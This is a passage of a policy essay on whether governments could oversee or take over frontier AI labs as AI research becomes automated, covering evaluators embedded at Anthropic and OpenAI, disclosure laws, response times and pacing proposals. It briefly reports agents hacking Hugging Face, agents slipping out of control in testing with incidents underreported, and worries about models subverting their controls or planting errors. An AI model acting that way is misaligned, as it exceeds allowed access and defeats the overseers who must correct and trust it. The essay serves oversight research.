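All this makes AI know-how look easier to pass on than that of the laser builders or the bomb designers. One reason is that AI research mostly produces software. Copies of a program are identical, whereas a small difference in one part can make two lasers built to the same plan behave differently. Large training runs are less predictable because they use tens of thousands of chips that can fail or slow down, so researchers' intuition may remain most valuable there.

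On the other side, followers have mostly stayed behind. Chinese labs have kept within months of the American ones without taking the lead, as we would expect if finished methods spread quickly but the judgement needed to find new ones does not. But Chinese labs also have far fewer chips, so we can't tell from their position how much of the gap is due to know-how. A short delay also matters more at the frontier of AI than it did with lasers. jhallard puts the whole American lead at seven months, so know-how that takes a rival half a year to work out could account for most of it.

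### Whether automation creates new tacit knowledge

People who direct agents are developing skills of their own. When an agent failed, Lopopolo's team usually worked out which tool or piece of information it lacked, rather than telling it to try harder. The engineers also learned that agents copy whatever patterns they find in the code, including bad ones, so small faults spread. The team spent every Friday cleaning up the code until it wrote down its principles and had agents do the cleaning. Lopopolo says the team is still learning where human judgement helps most and how to build it into the system.

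This kind of know-how probably gives the people who have it less leverage than bomb designers had. Nobody has been directing such agents for more than a few years, so a newcomer has less to catch up on. The most useful lessons also spread quickly. Lopopolo, for example, published many of them in a blog post. Each new model may also make some of the skill unnecessary. A lab would still be in trouble if everyone who understood its agents' tools left in the same week, but it might recover within months.

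Meanwhile, researchers may lose some of their skills. One employee told Anthropic they had last written code about five months earlier. Another said that colleagues who used to ask each other for small favours, such as help getting a script to run, now ask Claude. The laser builders passed on much of their know-how through this kind of contact between colleagues. A junior researcher who never has to find out why a training run crashed may not develop the judgement that makes senior researchers hard to replace.

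If this continues, MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about bomb designers could apply to AI researchers. The lab's know-how would survive in its models, but fewer and fewer people could do the work without them. The lab would then find it harder to go back to human research if a government cut off its access to its models. It could pay people to do some research by hand, just as the weapons laboratories give their designers work to keep them in practice, but competition would discourage this.

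People may lack some of the new knowledge entirely. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks "and I don't understand why", and realising that they no longer knew what they had been doing. People have never fully understood why some training runs succeed, but they used to know at least what they had tried and why. If agents make thousands of small design choices a day, people may be unable to learn the reasons for them unless the agents record them.

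The lab would then depend on its models to explain its own work. Executives could ask a model why a system behaves as it does, but they would have little way to check the answer. A government that replaced those executives would understand the lab about as well as they had. But it would have to rely on explanations from models the previous owners had trained, and would need its own people or systems to judge whether those explanations were true.

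## Whether a government can see the shift and act in time

A government that waits for automation before taking over a lab has to judge when the lab no longer needs its researchers. If it moves too early, the researchers can still ruin the takeover by leaving, but if it waits too long, the lab's models may be far ahead of anything officials can buy or check. Officials need evidence about internal models to judge the timing, and the labs hold nearly all of it.

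### What officials can learn about internal models

To see the shift in time, a government needs to watch more than the products a lab sells. The Institute for Progress notes that as of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in AI progress. METR, which had seen Anthropic's internal data, thought by October that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both results may be right, since Epoch AI tracks the whole field and METR studied one company. But an official who followed only public test scores would have had little reason to think automation had changed anything.

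State laws add a little. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier labs to publish safety frameworks that also cover models used internally. According to IFP, neither law requires a lab to reveal anything specific about automated research. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July.

Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from reports that labs choose to publish, and these can be weak, late or incomplete. In May, METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR also thought that the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already have passed an early warning threshold, but this view was published only on 5 November, 16 weeks later. Brinsa points out that the public version of Anthropic's August report left out an admission in the private version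 that the speed-up might plausibly exceed a factor of two.

Labs may also leave incidents out of their public reports. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but publicly reported only 27 cases.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's, could narrow this gap. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Someone inside the lab can also check things that no test of a model reveals, such as whether the company monitors every internal use.

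Anthropic has gone furthest. In October it gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). It cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious users and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. A government would want those compute and training details to judge how fast research is speeding up.

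METR did secure the right to reveal that Anthropic removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Its October assessment therefore includes a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see roughly where the gaps are.

Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab employees. METR has since been frank about Anthropic's redactions, which answers some of that doubt. The objection about authority still holds, because METR can only publish or leave, whereas a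 bank supervisor works for an agency that can punish the bank.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that this kind of work has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

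Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or controls, or those of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes stricter terms, which give its staff six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. The staff cannot publish anything about internal-only models, which matter most for automated research.

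| Source of information | Who gets the full version | What the public does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks under state law | Everyone | How far the lab has automated its research |
| METR's work at Anthropic | METR's team | Whatever Anthropic redacts, which so far includes most of the strongest evidence |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Results on internal-only models, and anything OpenAI redacts |
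| Voluntary federal testing before release | Federal agencies | Classified and confidential results |

Of these, only federal testing gives the government more information than the public gets. It covers models headed for release, so it would miss an automated researcher that a lab kept for its own use. According to the Cairo Review, an executive order set up this voluntary 30-day channel in June 2026. The order ruled out a licensing scheme, though several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access anyway.

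Officials also get information informally. Anthropic has engineers working inside the NSA, and Amazon, which rents computers to Anthropic, reportedly alerted the administration to the flaw in Fable 5. Officials can learn a lot from such contacts about what a new model can do, particularly in hacking, but much less about whether the lab could now operate without its staff.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 may help, because its signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards are ready. OpenAI presents its four pilots as meeting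 the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but thinks the pilots fall short of Altman's promise.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators may see, how they should report or who should pay them. Accenture, the consulting firm that will evaluate Anthropic's models, also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has some reason not to alarm those clients.

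Legislators know less than the evaluators do. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. A week later, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that the need to keep secrets from rivals does not justify keeping them from a committee.

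A British committee has little power over an American company, but a committee of Congress could subpoena the same report, so the US government's ignorance is partly a choice. Even the full report might not settle much, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Officials would need staff who could argue with both METR and Anthropic's researchers.

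IFP lists figures that would be more useful than benchmark scores, including how much compute a lab spends on experiments that AI designed, how often people step in on each kind of task, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. A government could use the same figures to estimate how much damage a walkout would do. But IFP wants labs to publish these figures voluntarily, and would reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management and incidents.

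Two bills in Congress would create such duties. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require labs to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research. Of all these proposals, this requirement comes closest to an official warning of the shift.

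### How quickly a government can respond

In 2026 the US government sometimes acted very quickly. Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls three days later. Courts and legislatures took much longer. Each month of delay matters more as research speeds up, because a lab working at s times the old pace makes s × t months' worth of progress at the old pace during a delay of t months.

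| Government response | Time taken | Lab's progress meanwhile, at twice the old pace | At ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5, from its launch | 3 days | 6 days | 1 month |
| Auditors under the White House accord, from signing to deadline | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Appeals ruling on Anthropic, from the Pentagon's order to remove Claude | Nearly 7 months | 13 months | 5.6 years |
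| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a bill in August 2026 | At least 15 months | At least 2.5 years | At least 12.5 years |

Even without any acceleration, the court case moved slowly compared with model development. Between the Pentagon's order in March and the ruling in September, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and, nine weeks later, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

However, slow courts don't always hurt the state. The Pentagon kept replacing Claude while the case was in court, so the delay did more harm to the company that wanted the court's help. Courts might rule faster on an outright seizure, as they did when Truman seized the steel mills.

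A bigger limit is that the fast measures were all ways of stopping something. An official can block an export within days, but a rule about automated research has to define what it covers, and Congress has to agree on it. The Fable 5 order was also a response to a public event on a known date, whereas a lab can stop needing its researchers without announcing anything, and perhaps without its managers noticing at first.

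It was also unclear who had the authority to act. The Cairo Review describes cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising a decision on Fable 5. It predicts that future disputes will produce more formal powers, and says government control may grow mainly through such crises rather than through legislation. IFP would prefer the White House to assign roles in advance, with the Commerce Department leading on frontier AI.

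How much this slowness matters depends on when AI research is automated. In a simple forecasting model from METR, which IFP cites, AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. That would leave Congress time to pass a law, find its faults and amend it. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have talked of full automation by 2028, which would leave time for perhaps one law if work on it starts soon.

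### Proposals for controlling the pace

One way to make up for slow institutions is to agree on the response in advance. In July, more than 1,300 lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support work towards this (full text in Clark, *Import AI 467*). The statement warns that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories, who included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, want an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

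The statement is nonbinding and calls for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown itself. Amodei has since gone further, though only with nonbinding proposals. In September he called on companies to pace frontier AI development, and at the start of December he proposed principles for AI legislation that include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, according to White.

IFP thinks "pacing" is too vague and defines it as an if-then rule. The government and the labs would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous and set a threshold for each. If a lab crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move some of its compute and staff to other work. That work might include bringing existing models into wider use, making further automation safer, or strengthening defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. A lab pacing itself this way might still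 improve its models much faster than labs do today.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI, would write the guidelines. These would cover the thresholds, how much human oversight automated research needs, and how to move researchers and compute without ruining the companies. IFP does not think the current situation justifies triggering the rule. Its 23 recommendations are advice, and many need Congress or the White House to act.

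The difficult part is determining whether the threshold has been crossed. Suppose it were twice the old pace of progress. METR's estimates for Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 times that pace, depending on the assumptions, so the company might be far below the threshold or far above it. A lab that wanted to continue could defend the low estimate, and officials without their own experts would struggle to dispute it. Lorica raises the even more basic question of what should count as AI-driven self-improvement.

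IFP thinks the US government could probably enforce a domestic limit today by threatening legal action, but American labs might then lose ground to Chinese ones. A reliable agreement with China would need ways to check what happens inside data centres. IFP therefore wants government and industry to develop the technology for these checks together and to build one data centre that outsiders can fully verify.

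In November, two days after the attorney general sued OpenAI, California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed mandatory safety standards, an emergency power to shut AI down and a cap on self-improving AI. None of this was law when Way Into AI reported it on 19 November. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so the proposals could affect them a great deal. The proposals could also bring California into conflict with the federal government, which, for fear of China, might want a lab to continue when the state wanted it to stop.

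Foreign governments are following these ideas but have little say in them. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) records a question from David Reed, a Conservative MP, about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model and about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt AI development. The minister replied that Britain regularly discusses AI with the United States, but did not say whether either subject had come up. A pause in releases wouldn't slow automated research much, because the lab's staff could keep using the model, and the public would fall further behind them.

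If the law limited self-improvement by requiring labs to keep people closely involved in research, labs would still need staff who could refuse to do the work. A government that imposed such a limit for safety would therefore delay the point at which it could easily take over a lab. The effect would be small if the staff only signed forms, because the lab could replace them with others who would sign.

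### Whether a state could keep a lab at the frontier

If a government notices in time and takes control, it then has to build the next model, and few of its staff know how. IFP has recommended that CAISI grow to 184 staff with a budget of $84 million a year, and calls this a minimum. OpenAI's planned spending on compute for 2026 equals that annual budget about every 15 hours. Based on its plans with Accenture, Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $200 million a year in independent evaluation. The NSA and the national laboratories have far more technical staff than CAISI, but probably very few who have trained a frontier model.

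Automated researchers could fill much of this gap. The state could run thousands of copies to explain the lab's code, plan experiments and watch training runs. But these would be the lab's models, trained by the managers the government had just overruled. Officials might not be able to tell an accidental error from a planted one. The Pentagon already had this fear about Anthropic when the company was an ordinary supplier, and two appeals judges thought it reasonable.

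The government could ask a rival lab's models to check the work. This requires rivals that the government doesn't control, with models different enough not to have the same faults. A single national project that merged the leading labs, as Aschenbrenner forecast, would remove this check. Another safeguard is to train people before a crisis. IFP wants CAISI to station staff inside frontier labs, where they would learn how a lab works while its researchers are still there to teach them.

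The state might also own a lab without running it. The US government owns the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, but contractors manage them. A nationalised AI lab could work in much the same way, keeping its executives and most of its staff under a new owner. This would avoid a sudden loss of expertise. The state would still depend on the people it had meant to control, but it would have more power to inspect their work and choose their successors.

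A lab could run short of money after a government takeover, even if its research went well. Private labs pay for chips with money from customers and investors, and a takeover might drive both away. The Cairo Review predicts that more government control over releases will make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad, because Washington can't cut off access to them. Officials would also want compute for their own agencies, as they did when Anthropic tried to widen access to Mythos. If Congress had to replace the lost money, the lab's budget would depend on a yearly political negotiation.

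Security would slow the lab as well. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, estimated that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. It also found that data centres rely on many parts made in China, and warned that existing sites might be impossible to upgrade to the standard a national project would need. If so, a government would have to choose between running its project in vulnerable buildings and waiting for new ones. IFP still lists agreeing on guidelines for protecting weights and testing them in a government facility as future tasks, so the state does not seem to have a secure site ready.

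Even a modest disruption could set a lab back by months. Suppose all the leading labs work at twice the old pace, and a takeover halves one lab's speed for six months. In that time its rivals make a year's worth of progress at the old pace and it makes half a year's worth, which leaves it three months behind them at their current speed. By some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, so the state could lose the whole lead by taking over the lab that held it. Automation reduces this danger if the AI systems keep working as before, but increases it if new managers halt the research while they work out whether to trust the systems.

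China's government has less need to wait for a particular moment because it already has many ways to direct its labs, which The Cairo Review calls steering. Labs have to register their models, and officials can influence the labs through party channels, data rules, state purchasing and access to compute. Beijing can therefore probably see a change and act on it sooner than Washington can. It has so far preferred steering to takeovers, partly for fear of driving away talent. Automation would weaken that reason for restraint, since AI systems don't emigrate or start rival companies, although a shortage of chips would limit how many China could run. According to The Cairo Review, evidence that an American lab had crossed a dangerous threshold could push Beijing towards harder measures, and a Chinese breakthrough could push Washington the same way. Each government may also mistake the other's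 closer ties with its labs for preparation for war, and so take control of its own labs earlier.
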